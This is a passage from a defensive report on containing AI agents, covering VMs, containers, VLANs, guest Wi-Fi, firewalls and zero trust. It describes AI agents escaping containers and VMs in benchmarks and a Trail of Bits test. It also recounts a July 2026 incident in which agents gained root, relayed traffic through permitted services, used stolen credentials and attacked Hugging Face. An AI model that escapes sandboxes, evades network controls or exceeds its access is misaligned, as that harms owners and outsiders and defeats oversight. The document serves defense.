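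On Linux, KVM, a part of the host's kernel (the core of the operating system), manages a VM's processor and memory, and a program called QEMU often imitates its devices. ESXi, a VMware hypervisor that companies install directly on servers, runs a program called VMX for each VM. *The Great VM Escape*, an analysis by the security company Huntress, explains that VMX also handles clipboard sharing and drag-and-drop. VMX is an attacker's first target because it processes data that the VM supplies. If it mishandles an unusual request, code in the VM may be able to take it over.

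### Containers, substitute kernels and small VMs

A container shares the host's kernel. When a program in the container opens a file, it sends a request to that kernel, which checks the request against the container's limits. The Linux kernel accepts more than 300 kinds of request, and a flaw in the code that handles any request the container is allowed to make may give the program control of the host.

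gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a substitute kernel in between. The substitute runs as an ordinary program, answers most requests itself and makes only a limited set of requests to the host's kernel. gVisor (2026) demonstrates OpenClaw and two other agents running in separate gVisor sandboxes. The demonstration shows that agents work there, but doesn't test how well the sandboxes hold.

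Firecracker, which Amazon developed for its cloud services, runs small VMs. It still relies on KVM, but it leaves out the display and most other virtual devices, which could contain flaws.

| Design | What the agent's code deals with directly | What an escape has to break |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | The host's kernel or the container software |
| gVisor | A substitute kernel | The substitute, then the host's kernel through a limited set of requests |
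| Ordinary VM | Its own kernel and many virtual devices | The device program or the hypervisor |
| Small VM, such as Firecracker | Its own kernel and a few virtual devices | The same parts, with much less code to search for flaws |

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that large companies that run AI models for customers typically use small VMs or gVisor. Much open-source agent software, including OpenClaw, relies on ordinary Docker containers. Docker now also offers sandboxes that run OpenClaw in small VMs, with a proxy that can block connections to unapproved addresses.

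### Escapes in real attacks

On 4 March 2025, VMware released fixes for three flaws that attackers were already using. CVE-2025-22226 leaked memory from the VMX process, CVE-2025-22224 let an attacker run code as that process, and CVE-2025-22225 let that code escape the VMX sandbox into the ESXi kernel. Together, the flaws let an attacker inside a VM take full control of the server.

In December 2025, Huntress found intruders using an escape toolkit that supported 155 versions of ESXi. The company has moderate confidence that the toolkit used these three flaws. One part of it dated from November 2023, more than a year before the fixes. The intruders had probably entered through the victim's VPN, and they had an administrator account for its whole Windows domain before they deployed the toolkit. Huntress stopped them before any ransomware ran. Securing the VPN and the administrator account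 would have stopped the intruders well before they could attack the hypervisor.

Ransomware groups now exploit CVE-2025-22225 too, according to Arete's *2025 VMware ESXi Vulnerability Exploited by Ransomware Groups*. On 8 January 2026, ten months after the fixes, more than 30,000 ESXi servers reachable from the internet could still have been vulnerable to CVE-2025-22224, according to Shadowserver figures cited by SecurityWeek. Nobody knows how many VMs attackers have tried to escape from, so these cases of exploitation don't give a failure rate.

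If the example office runs its login server, file server and agent as three VMs on one physical server, an escape from the agent's VM exposes all three. Running the agent on separate hardware avoids this.

Counts of known flaws don't measure how often isolation fails. Marchand and colleagues cite a 2025 survey that catalogued more than 200 container weaknesses, but it covers everything from hardware to management software, and many of the weaknesses won't exist on any given machine. The number of flaws found each year also rises when more people, or more AI models, look for them.

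### What a hacking contest measures

The Zero Day Initiative's Pwn2Own contest does have a known number of attempts, so a success rate can be calculated. Researchers attack fully updated products on stage within a time limit, using flaws they found beforehand. The results below come from the daily reports in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (Childs, 2025) and *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026). They include successes that relied partly or wholly on flaws somebody had already reported.

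| Target | Successful attempts, 2025 | Successful attempts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines | 6 of 7 | 1 of 2 |
| Container software | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Coding assistants | – | 10 of 11 |

Seven of the nine attempts succeeded, but teams choose their targets and prepare in advance, and a team that finds no flaw has little reason to enter. The 78% success rate therefore shows that prepared attacks on VMs usually work, but it doesn't measure how often VMs fail in general.

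The contest's prizes roughly indicate how hard a product is to attack, although they also reflect how widely companies use it. Childs reports that in 2025 an escape from VirtualBox, a free program for running VMs on a PC, earned $40,000. The first successful attack on ESXi in the contest's history earned $150,000.

Contestants also broke into coding assistants such as Codex, Claude Code and Cursor, the kind of agents an owner might put in a VM, in 10 of 11 attempts. Childs lists prizes of $20,000 to $40,000 for such attacks on the first day in 2026, when the flaws were new to the vendor or the attempt was the first on its target. An outsider may therefore find it much easier to take over the agent than to break out of the VM.

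### Tests of AI models inside containers

Marchand and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, measured how often AI models could escape from containers with known weaknesses. In each of their 18 tasks, the model could run commands in a container and had to read a file outside it. The weaknesses ranged from careless settings to flaws in the kernel. Each container ran inside a VM, so a model that escaped the container was still confined to the VM.

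Each model tried each task five times. GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%, although a later section of the paper gives 56% for Opus 4.5. On medium-difficulty tasks, both succeeded 40% of the time, and neither solved any of the hardest tasks. Many runs cost about $1.

GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of runs, less often than the older GPT-5. It stopped before using up its budget in 92% of its failures, so the lower rate may partly reflect reluctance rather than inability.

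About two months after the first results, the researchers tested newer models. Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once, and the sandbox crashed in all 14 of its failed attempts. If it made 90 attempts, as the original design implies, it succeeded in about 84% of them. But the newer models could use 40 times as much text per attempt, so better models don't account for all of the improvement.

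The researchers planted a weakness in every container, so the rates measure how often a model exploits a weakness that is present. A carefully configured, fully updated container should do better. But the weaknesses that models exploited most reliably were settings that people also get wrong in practice. The models also found four routes that the researchers hadn't intended, including a default login that still worked on the surrounding VM.

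The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a hypervisor as the minimum barrier, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary permissions. The benchmark supports that advice for containers but doesn't test the hypervisor, because its rules excluded hypervisor attacks.

### An AI agent against an ordinary VM

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a test that targeted the hypervisor. A staff member told GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to escape from a QEMU/KVM VM and read a file on the host.

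Within about an hour, the agent crashed the host using a flaw that had become public a few weeks earlier. The tester counts this as the first of three escapes, although the attack froze the host without giving the agent control of it. After a kernel update, the agent escaped through two flaws in libslirp, a library that provides network access for VMs. Developers had already fixed both flaws, but Debian 12, the tester's version of Linux, hadn't received the fixes.

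The tester then rebuilt QEMU and libslirp from their latest source code and removed features the VM didn't need. The agent worked for roughly 12 hours and escaped again, this time using four flaws, three of them previously unknown. It also found three unpatched flaws that it didn't use in the escape. One was in code for drawing the screen, and the attack on it failed because the tester had turned off the VM's display.

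The experiment involved one tester and one machine, and the host had some processor protections switched off. The disabled protections don't obviously explain the result, because the agent found processor attacks too unreliable to use. The tester had also ordered the agent to escape, so the experiment measures what the model can do, not how often it would try to escape without being told to.

The same agent failed to escape from Firecracker, although it crashed the host through kernel flaws that already had fixes. A single failed attempt doesn't prove that Firecracker is secure, and Trail of Bits thinks the agent might have succeeded with more time. The result still supports choosing a VM with fewer features and a system that receives updates quickly. Crashes were common in both this test and the container benchmark, so an owner whose agent repeatedly crashes its VM should find out why before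 restarting it.

Few owners will run GPT-5.6-Cyber, but a freely available model could match the August 2026 result by about March 2027 if the four-to-seven-month lag AISI found for open-weight models also applies to VM escapes.

AI models are also finding flaws in other barriers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber found two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that can be combined to escape one of the browser's internal sandboxes. Software for running models locally also needs updates. In November, the Zero Day Initiative (2026) published research on container escapes through Docker Model Runner.

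### The host layer of the July 2026 incident

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also escaped their containers at OpenAI. On 9 July, two agents separately obtained root access, meaning full administrator control, on the VM that ran their test containers, but they were still inside that VM. When one of them tried to reach the internet, OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, and the agent got out only by exploiting the package server.

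On 19 July, agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape a package-server container and gain root access on its host machine, then moved laterally from there. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the server earlier that month without fixing the flaw, which was already weeks old. Installing the update that fixed it would have closed that route.

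OpenAI afterwards required all work in that research environment to run in small VMs and initially blocked all of the environment's outbound connections. Both changes were needed, because the VMs closed only the route through the shared kernel and the network block closed only the route through the package server.

Another sandbox held during the incident. An agent took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service that runs customers' code, and gained root access inside the customer's container. Modal confirmed that its platform and isolation remained intact. As in the AISI runs, though, the isolation didn't protect outsiders. The agent used the container to relay its attack on Hugging Face.

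### When nothing has to break

An intruder often doesn't need a flaw in the hypervisor, because the owner has connected the sandbox to something outside it.

Shared folders are one way this confinement can fail. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) describes research that Pillar Security published in July 2026. Without leaving its sandbox, the agent wrote a file in a shared folder, and a trusted program on the host later ran a command from that file. A family can reduce this risk by sharing only the folder the agent needs, making it read-only where possible, and never opening the agent's output with a program that runs commands from the files it opens.

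If a VM shares a clipboard with its host and a parent copies a bank password on the host, software in the VM may be able to read it. Turning off clipboard sharing prevents this and causes little inconvenience.

The Docker socket is a particular danger with containers. Programs use it to send Docker instructions, and an owner might connect it to the agent's container so that the agent can start other containers. Anyone who controls the agent can then tell Docker to start a container with access to the host's whole disk. Marchand and colleagues recount a 2024 test in which OpenAI's o1 model found a misconfigured Docker control interface and used it to read protected files.

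The owner can delete a compromised VM and restore a clean copy, but this doesn't cancel any keys an intruder has copied from it. Giving the agent its own key makes cancelling easier, because nothing else relies on that key.

### Bridged and NAT networking

A VM's network setting determines how it appears to the other devices in the home. With a bridged network card, the VM gets its own address from the router and becomes a thirteenth device in the example home. Any of the other twelve can open a connection to it, so an infected TV box could try to reach the agent's control panel directly.

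The usual alternative is network address translation (NAT), in which the host rewrites the VM's traffic so that it appears to come from the host. Other devices can't start a connection to the VM unless the owner sets up a rule allowing it. But the host forwards the VM's outgoing requests, so the VM can still connect to the printer, the camera and the storage box. NAT alone does little to limit the damage an agent can do on a flat network.

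To limit what the agent can reach, the family needs a rule on the host that blocks the VM's traffic to local addresses, except the storage box. The rule should also block traffic to the host itself, because in the Trail of Bits test the agent reached a print service on the host through the VM's networking and found a known flaw in it. AppArmor, a Linux feature that limits which files a program can use, kept that attack from reaching the target file.

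Bridging does let the router distinguish the VM's traffic from the host's, which helps an owner put the VM on a separate VLAN.

Outbound internet access needs its own limits. According to the bdtechtalks article *How prompt injection broke Nvidia's sandboxed OpenClaw agent*, Nvidia's sandboxed version of OpenClaw left sensitive data open to theft through its outgoing connections. The article still describes the sandboxed version as much safer than the many coding agents that run directly on the host with all the user's permissions.

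### Whether a sandbox can hold a capable agent

Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote about the question in September 2026, mostly to assess other people's arguments. The security writer Bruce Schneier had already answered it briefly in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), which introduces the Trail of Bits result with the words "It won't work".

The best argument for sandboxing is that the known failures had ordinary causes. OpenAI left a kernel unpatched, gave its agents a package server that could reach the internet, and let a run continue after an alert. Stronger designs did better. The agent that escaped QEMU did not escape Firecracker, and Modal's isolation held. One reader of Schneier's blog argued that capable agents can be contained and that the experimenters had used the wrong tools. On this view, the OpenAI incident is evidence of poor containment and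 reveals little about what good containment could do.

Whiteley (2026) objects in *The AI escape is a red herring* that owners have no easy way to know which kind they have. Even the tester at Trail of Bits, a security professional, hadn't heard of a library that his usual VM depended on.

A deeper objection is that an agent needs connections to be useful and can do harm through them without escaping. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green draws this lesson from the message board that OpenAI's agents shared. He argues that personal agents connected by email, chat and shared documents have what a worm needs to spread. The worm would be a message that takes over one agent, which then passes it to the next. OpenAI researchers have shown that models will spread such messages, but Green knew of no case outside tests.

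Better hypervisors would not stop a worm like this, because every message would travel through a connection the owner had approved. CoSAI, an industry group for AI security, similarly says that a sandbox controls whether an agent can reach a resource, while separate permissions have to control what it may do there. If the home agent can send email from a parent's account, running it in a VM doesn't limit what it writes.

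The risk also changes as agents improve. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) explains that failures have become less likely but could do more damage. The company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. A sandbox that was adequate for an agent with few permissions may not be enough once the owner adds more.

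Schneier's answer is too strong for an ordinary assistant. A VM still contains code that has no working escape, and it protects the host's files from accidents such as a mistaken deletion. It is much less dependable against a capable model that is trying to get out, especially if the VM has many features and is updated slowly. It does not protect against misuse of the agent's own email account or tokens.

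Another reader of Schneier's blog recommended a separate computer with tightly restricted connections. For the family, this could be an old laptop that still receives updates and holds only what the agent needs. An intruder who took it over would find no banking sessions on it, and there would be no hypervisor to escape from. On a flat network, though, the laptop could still connect to every other device in the home.

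## VLANs and guest Wi-Fi: how they divide a network and how they fail

If the family sets aside an old laptop for the agent, it needs to reach the storage box and the internet, but not the camera or the parent's work laptop. A VLAN can enforce those limits if the family's router and switch support it. A switch joins a network's cables, and most home routers have a small one built in.

### One packet on its way to the storage box

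On a flat network, the agent's laptop and the storage box have addresses in the same range. The laptop broadcasts a query to find which device has the storage box's address, receives a reply and sends its packet directly to the box through the switch. The packet doesn't pass through the router's firewall, even if the switch is built into the router.

Now suppose the family plugs the laptop into a socket that belongs to VLAN 20 and leaves everything else on VLAN 10. Each VLAN has its own range of addresses, and a packet for the storage box takes a longer route:

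1. The laptop finds that the storage box's address is outside its own range, so it sends the packet to the router.
2. The switch adds a tag, a short label containing the number 20, because the packet came in through a VLAN 20 socket. It delivers packets with this tag only to other VLAN 20 sockets and to the router.
3. The router reads the tag, works out that the storage box is on VLAN 10 and goes down its list of rules until one matches.
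4. If that rule allows the packet, the router changes the tag to 10 and the switch delivers the packet to the storage box. If the rule blocks it, the router discards it.

The router tracks connections it has allowed, so the storage box's replies don't need their own rule. Changing the laptop's settings won't move it to VLAN 10, because the switch sets the tag. But a socket set to carry several VLANs, like the one that leads to the router, accepts tags from the connected device, so the family should never plug the agent's laptop into one.

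Whether the VLAN protects anything depends on the rules in step 3. Many routers pass traffic between VLANs until the owner adds a rule against it. Without such a rule, the laptop no longer receives the other devices' announcements, but it can still connect to any of them if it tries the right address. A typical home range has about 250 addresses, and a program can try them all quickly. The industrial equipment that office users could reach in CISA's 2025 search was also on a VLAN.

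The family needs rules something like these:

| Order | Traffic from the agent's laptop | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | File sharing with the storage box | Allow |
| 2 | Anything to a local address | Block |
| 3 | Web traffic to any address | Allow |

The order of the rules matters, because with rule 2 at the top, the agent couldn't save any bills. A more dangerous mistake is to leave out rule 2, thinking that rule 3 covers only the internet. "Any address" in rule 3 includes the other VLANs too. Wool (2004), in *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, found that this was one of the two most common errors in company firewalls, though a rule like rule 3 is safe if an earlier one blocks the unwanted traffic.

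If the home also uses IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, it needs matching rules for those addresses. *Beyond the Checkbox*, a talk by Sosa, Ziegler and Johnson on security testing for companies that handle card payments, lists a forgotten IPv6 path as one of four hidden risks.

### Guest Wi-Fi as the home version

Many home routers have no VLAN settings, but most offer guest Wi-Fi, a second network name with its own password. Guests are supposed to get only internet access. Some routers do this with a VLAN or a similar internal division, while others only filter the traffic. A related setting, client isolation (called AP isolation in some router menus), is meant to stop devices on the same Wi-Fi from contacting each other.

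Moving the agent's laptop to the guest network is the quickest way to separate it from the other 11 devices, and it costs nothing. However, it normally cuts off the storage box too. Some routers can let guests use the local network, but that restores access to every device. It is safer to have the agent leave bills in a cloud folder and the storage box collect them, so the laptop never has to connect to the storage box.

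Client isolation is not part of the Wi-Fi standard. Each manufacturer has designed its own version, and until recently outsiders had done little to check how well these versions work.

### What the AirSnitch researchers found

In *AirSnitch* (2026), Zhou, Pu and colleagues tested five home routers, two free router operating systems (DD-WRT and OpenWrt) and four business-grade devices. They switched on client isolation and guest Wi-Fi wherever these were available. All 11 failed at least one test, and so did the two university networks that the researchers tested with permission.

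A failure could mean several things, and some are worse than others:

| What the attacker's device could do | Devices that allowed it |
|---|---|
| Send traffic to another device on the same Wi-Fi network | 11 of 11 |
| Send traffic from the guest network to a device on the main one | 7 of 11 |
| Intercept a main-network device's traffic from the guest network | 6 of 11 |

All five home routers let guest traffic through to the main network. The router firmware DD-WRT and OpenWrt did not, because they kept the two networks on separate internal switches.

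An attacker who can send traffic to a camera doesn't control it, unless the camera accepts requests without a password. This kind of failure therefore leaves the home about as exposed as it would be on a flat network. Interception is more serious, but encryption still protects most web traffic. Zhou and colleagues cite figures showing that 6% of pages loaded on Windows and 20% on Linux are not encrypted, and they expect local services to use encryption less often.

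The attacker needs a device within radio range that is already on the Wi-Fi. They can join with a password or take over a device that is connected. Kaspersky notes that some of the attacks also require knowing the victim's network address. For these reasons, SANS Institute's *AirSnitch and Wi-Fi Client Isolation* classes home networks without untrusted devices as lower-risk. That group doesn't include a family that moves an agent to guest Wi-Fi because they don't trust it. A VM offers some protection, since several of the attacks need direct control of the Wi-Fi adapter, which code in an ordinary VM doesn't have unless it escapes.

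Eleven devices are too few to estimate what share of all routers would fail. The researchers also ran the home routers as access points behind another router, and these routers might enforce their guest rules differently when connected directly to the internet. Some of the software was old, such as the TP-Link router's version from July 2023. But most of the weaknesses come from how manufacturers designed isolation, so newer software doesn't necessarily remove them.

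The manufacturers' replies varied. LANCOM confirmed the findings and added a setting that closes one of the gaps, D-Link sent the researchers two routers for further tests, and Ubiquiti was still deciding what to do when the paper appeared. Arista (2026), whose equipment was not in the test, wrote in June that there would be no patch because the problem lies in how customers configure their networks. Its notice lists no affected software but warns that the attacks can work against all Arista access points unless customers follow the recommended settings. Cambium Networks' *Airsnitch* recommends extending client isolation across the whole network, along with other settings. Grandstream's *AirSnitch* (2026) gives similar advice and states that it is not a vulnerability advisory. Owners who are waiting for an update may need to change their settings instead.

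The most useful change is to give the guest network its own VLAN. When Zhou and colleagues did this on a TP-Link business access point, all of their attacks stopped working. That result comes from one device, but the SANS Institute also recommends a separate VLAN for each Wi-Fi name, enforced at the wired switch. Only a few of the tested devices seemed to support VLANs without new software.

### Errors in firewall rules

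Even a VLAN that separates traffic perfectly depends on the router's rules, which people often get wrong. In a 2004 study, Wool checked the rules of 37 company firewalls, collected in 2000 and 2001, for 12 kinds of error. Nine of the 12 each appeared in more than half of the firewalls. Almost 80% of the firewalls had a rule that let any kind of traffic in from outside, and a similar share let people manage the firewall over insecure connections.

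*Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2010) repeated the exercise with 84 firewalls from two manufacturers, using rules from 2003 to 2005 and a list of 36 errors. More than 60% had a rule that let at least one source send any kind of traffic anywhere. More than 45% had a rule that allowed any kind of traffic between some of the company's own network segments, which is the kind of traffic that VLAN rules are supposed to control.

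Larger sets of rules contained more errors. For one manufacturer's firewalls, Wool measured complexity by multiplying the number of rules by the number of network connections, then adding the number of named devices and groups. If C is the complexity, the number of errors is roughly:

errors ≈ 8 × log₁₀(C) − 10

A firewall with a complexity of 1,000 would have about 14 of the 36 errors, and one with a complexity of 10,000 would have about 22. Wool concludes that a company should give a new segment its own small firewall instead of adding more rules to the main one.

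The formula alone doesn't justify that advice. It predicts about 12 errors for a complexity of 500, so two such firewalls would have about 23 in total, while a single firewall of 1,000 would have 14. Splitting the rules helps when traffic must cross both firewalls, because it would have to pass through a gap in each. For the family, the practical lesson is to keep the rule list short enough to read from top to bottom.

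These rules are more than 20 years old, and they came from organisations that had asked for an audit or bought software to do one, perhaps because they suspected a problem. Wool also co-founded the company that sells the software. But *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (Wool, 2009) found no fewer errors in the rules of firewalls running newer software, which makes sense because people write the rules. It explains that the 2004 study had found an improvement because one manufacturer had made its default settings safer, but upgraded firewalls kept their old rules. Someone who buys a new router and restores a backup of the old settings may likewise restore the old mistakes.

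### Newer audits and segmentation tests

Recent figures suggest that the problem persists, at least at industrial sites. *Launched* (2026), a summary of annual findings from the industrial security company Dragos, reports that 81% of the company's assessments found poor segmentation between the office network and the plant's control systems. "Poor" is an assessor's judgement, so the share of sites where an intruder could have crossed may differ. Dragos also reports that 73% of all the incidents it has ever investigated involved stolen logins for a VPN or a jump host, a machine that staff use to get from one segment to another. Those intruders may not have needed an error in the rules, because they had logins for a permitted crossing.

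Companies that take card payments should be a better source, because they have to test their segmentation. An older version of the industry's standard, quoted in SecureTrust's *Penetration Testing of Segmentation Controls for PCI DSS*, applies to companies that use segmentation to separate their card systems from other networks. It requires testers to try to break through at least once a year and after any change to the segmentation.

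Testing firms publish few segmentation test results in a form that lets readers calculate a failure rate. Blaze Infosec's *Common PCI DSS Penetration Testing Findings* reports an average of 3.1 vulnerabilities per project in 2025, more than a third of them rated high or critical, but that average covers every kind of flaw, including those in segmentation. Sosa and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that only 14.3% of organisations stayed fully compliant with the card standard throughout 2023, down from 27.9% in 2019. That figure covers all of the standard's requirements, not just segmentation, but it suggests that many organisations that pass an audit don't stay compliant.

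Some companies never finish dividing their networks. For Cisco's *The Segmentation Report 2026* (2026), 400 security practitioners at American companies with at least 500 employees each described one failed segmentation project. More than 80% of the projects had several kinds of problems at once. Those that used VLANs or similar methods tended to fail because the team kept discovering devices it hadn't known about. Because the survey covered only failures, it can't show how often such projects fail. An owner with 12 devices has a much easier job, since they can list them all in one evening.

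### Ordinary ways around a boundary

A machine connected to two VLANs can carry traffic between them without going through the router. If the family's storage box has two network sockets, plugging one into each VLAN would let the agent save its files without any router rule, but an intruder who took over the box could move on to the rest of the home network. In the office, the same thing happens if someone's PC is cabled to the main network and also joins the agent's Wi-Fi. Sosa and colleagues include these "dual-homed" machines among the hidden risks they list.

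The router's settings page is another weak point, because anyone who can log in there can delete the rules. Wool counted it as an error if more than five machines could manage a firewall, and a home needs only one or two. Many routers keep separate rules for traffic addressed to the router itself, so blocking the agent's access to other VLANs may leave the settings page open to the agent. On the router, the agent's laptop should reach only the services it needs, such as looking up internet addresses.

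People also open gaps between VLANs for convenience. Device announcements normally stop at the edge of a VLAN, so a phone on one VLAN can't find a printer or television on another. Some routers can relay these announcements between VLANs. The relay only helps devices find each other, so people often add a broad rule allowing traffic between the VLANs to make printing work. SANS Institute warns that strict filtering breaks services such as AirPrint and Chromecast, and that the exceptions people then ask for can make lateral movement possible again. If the agent needs to print, a rule allowing one kind of traffic to one printer is enough.

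Temporary rules can also weaken the separation between VLANs. A technician may allow all traffic between two VLANs to find out why invoices aren't reaching the file server, then leave the rule in place after the problem is fixed. This is harder to manage in larger organisations. According to OpenAI, a gap can result from several apparently unrelated changes made over days or weeks, so no single change looks like the mistake.

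A shared administrator account can defeat rules that are otherwise correct. The office's router has to let the agent's computer connect to the file server. If the two machines share an administrator password, an intruder on the agent's computer can use that connection to take control of the server, not just open invoices, without breaking any of the router's rules. Separate passwords fix this without any change to the VLANs.

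The family can find most of these mistakes by using the agent's laptop to try to open the router's settings page and connect to each of the other 11 devices. Only the storage box should respond. The test takes a few minutes, and the family should repeat it after every change to the router.

### Permitted services as routes

Suppose the storage box is the only local device the agent's laptop can reach. An intruder on the laptop can still attack the box through the permitted connection. If the attack succeeds, the intruder is on VLAN 10 and can connect to the camera, the phones and the work laptop without passing through the router again. On the graph of possible moves, the family has removed the laptop's direct edges to ten devices, but an intruder who takes over the storage box can still reach all ten.

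The family can cut this route short by putting the storage box on a third VLAN. The agent's laptop and the family's own computers could then open connections to the box, but the router would block any connection the box opened to them. An intruder who took over the box would get its files but would find it much harder to reach other devices.

The July 2026 incident is the clearest example of an indirect path. OpenAI had provided its package server so that the test containers wouldn't need to connect to public software sites directly. The containers could reach the server, and the server could reach the internet, so blocking the containers' direct connections was not enough to isolate them.

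Agents had already used this route by 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and an internal team noticed some unauthorised internet access around then. Also on 26 May, agents on another task used a different permitted service, a controlled gateway for web browsing, to set up their own relay on Hugging Face's platform. Both services were permitted, but nobody had adequately restricted where requests could go from them.

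The agents also got around a network boundary at Hugging Face that restricted outside access to the company's code repositories. They used stolen credentials to add an outside machine to the company's private network, and could then download data the boundary was supposed to protect. Requiring company-approved hardware as well as a credential would probably have stopped that machine from joining.

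An owner can look for indirect paths by checking whether each permitted service can open connections to other places, whether it can store something that another machine will later pick up, and whether it runs commands or fetches web addresses when a user asks. A printer that only prints is fairly safe on all three counts. A file server is a concern because other machines may pick up what it stores, and OpenAI's package server turned out to be a problem on all three counts.

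### Two independent layers

After the incident, OpenAI gave high-risk work two separate layers of network control, one around the sandbox and another in the surrounding infrastructure. It removed the package server from the research environment where the agents had been running, and it is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that agents can still reach. OpenAI also bars high-risk work from accessing the internet, even indirectly, except for a service that supplies stored copies of web content for particular tasks.

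It also added controls to stop a compromised machine from changing its own boundary. Before that, on 19 July, agents that had gained control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems created new entry points there, which could have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

The layers have to be independent. If each of two layers fails against one attack in 100, and the failures are unrelated, both fail against one attack in 10,000. If the same stolen password opens both, the second layer adds nothing against an intruder who has it. Real layers are usually somewhere in between, because the same person often sets up both and makes the same mistake twice.

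The family can build a modest version by blocking local traffic on both the host and the router. If the agent escapes from a VM, it may be able to delete the host's rule, but the router's rule still applies. This works only if the router's password is not saved in the host's browser.

### Limiting outbound connections

The rules so far mostly concern local devices, and rule 3 still lets the agent's laptop contact the entire web. Companies have long paid less attention to outbound traffic than to inbound. In Wool's later study, more than 80% of firewalls let too many machines send email directly to the outside, and more than 60% allowed file-swapping services that companies rarely need.

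Egress control reverses rule 3, so the router blocks every outside address except those on a list. For the office agent, the list would include the email provider, the bookkeeping service and the sites that supply software updates. If the AI model runs on its supplier's computers, the agent has to reach those as well, so it can't be disconnected completely.

The simplest list of approved destinations uses numerical addresses, but it works poorly for cloud services because their addresses change and one address may serve many unrelated customers. A web proxy works better. The agent's machine sends all its web requests to the proxy, which checks each site's name against the list and forwards only approved requests. The router also has to block every other outgoing connection from that machine, or a program on it could bypass the proxy. The proxy should run on a separate device, since an intruder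 who controls the agent's machine could switch off anything running there.

A strict list of allowed sites is easier to keep for the office agent, which uses the same few services every day, than for the home agent. Schools and utility companies often send a link instead of attaching a document, and each link may lead to a different site. The family could add sites as they come up, or have the agent report the link so a parent can download the document. Both take effort, but allowing every site would remove most of the protection against a stranger's email telling the agent to send out the family's data.

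Agents can also send data out through approved sites. During the July incident, agents stored files in an outside user's account on a storage service and passed instructions and results through a public dataset on Hugging Face. A developer might reasonably have approved both services. It is therefore safer to approve each service for a specific purpose than to approve any reputable site. It is also safer to leave out sites that accept uploads unless the agent needs to upload something.

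### Cloud accounts beyond the firewall's view

Even after the office has done all of this, its agent can still misuse the bookkeeping account. The firewall has to allow the agent's connection to the bookkeeping service, because the agent can't do its job without it. The connection is encrypted, so the firewall can detect only the service's name, the time and the amount of data. Based on that information, entering an invoice would look almost the same as approving a payment to a stranger.

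The firewall usually can't detect which account the agent is using either. If the office allows its agent to use a popular cloud storage service, an outsider could open an account with the same service and use a prompt injection to make the agent copy the office's files into it. Some businesses use a proxy that decrypts web traffic and checks which account a request is for, but the proxy then handles every password and document in readable form, which makes it an attractive target.

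Email is even harder to control with network rules. The home agent has to contact the email provider to read the family's messages, and it can email anyone through the same provider. Neither a VLAN nor a list of approved sites can distinguish a reply to the school from a copy of the tax papers sent to a stranger. The family could prevent the leak by removing the agent's permission to send email in the account settings.

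## Zero-trust access: how it checks each request and how it fails

A firewall usually can't detect which account an agent is using on an outside service or what it does there. Zero trust moves the check closer to the service, where that information is available.

Rose and colleagues report that in 2004 the Jericho Forum, an industry group, was publicising the dangers of trusting devices because of their place on the network. John Kindervag later coined the name "zero trust" while at the research firm Forrester.

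### Who asks, what decides and what enforces

In the NIST design, the subject is the person or program making a request, together with the application and device in use, so an agent can itself be a subject. A policy engine decides whether to grant the request, and a policy administrator carries out the decision by opening or closing the connection. The enforcement point, often a gateway in front of a server, lets data through only on the administrator's instructions.

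The policy engine bases its decision on records of accounts and their permissions, the organisation's devices and their updates, and each resource's requirements, such as a second login factor. It may also use reports of current attacks. NIST's draft practical guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), also lists the user's location, the sensitivity of the resource and whether the user's behaviour is consistent. A product may combine these signals using a formula its maker keeps private, so the owner can't always predict its decisions.

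The gateway's position also affects how much an agent can reach after passing through it. Rose and colleagues compare the space behind the gateway to an airport's departure area, where everyone has passed the same security check and can walk around freely. This space is smaller when each server has its own gateway than when one gateway covers a whole server room. The office can't put its own gateway in front of a bookkeeping service that a supplier runs online, so it has to rely on the accounts and permissions the supplier offers.

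The final version of NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2025) documents systems that NIST built with 24 vendors. Over four years, the project produced 19 working examples from commercial products, including set-ups for branch offices and public Wi-Fi, according to Help Net Security's *19 ways to build zero trust*. The examples show that organisations can buy the parts and make them work together. They are weaker evidence that a 20-PC office could do so, because the vendors helped with the installation.

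### One request, allowed and then refused

Suppose the office puts a gateway in front of its file server and gives the agent its own account, which can read and save files in the invoice folder only. The agent's computer also runs a small connecting program. When the agent has an invoice to save, the request goes through these steps:

1. The connecting program sends the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine.
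2. The engine confirms the identity of the account and the computer, and checks that the computer has its latest updates.
3. The engine finds a rule that lets this account save files in the invoice folder, so it approves the request.
4. The administrator sets up an encrypted connection between the connecting program and the gateway, with a key that works only for this session.
5. The agent saves the invoice. The connection closes when the job is finished or a time limit runs out.

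Later, the agent opens an invoice containing a hidden instruction to collect the payroll files. Its request for them passes step 2 because the account and the computer are genuine. At step 3 the engine finds no rule for the payroll folder, so it refuses the request and the gateway opens no connection. A router rule that allows file sharing with the server would have let both requests through.

Some gateways check only the connection to a server, not which folder is requested. The file server's own permissions would then have to block the second request, so the office needs to set those correctly too.

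| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent saves an invoice | Allowed | Every check passes |
| The agent opens the payroll folder | Refused | Its account has no permission |
| An intruder uses the agent's password on another PC | Refused | The account works only from the agent's computer |
| A hijacked agent copies every file in the invoice folder | Allowed | Every check passes |

### A separate identity and permission for each task

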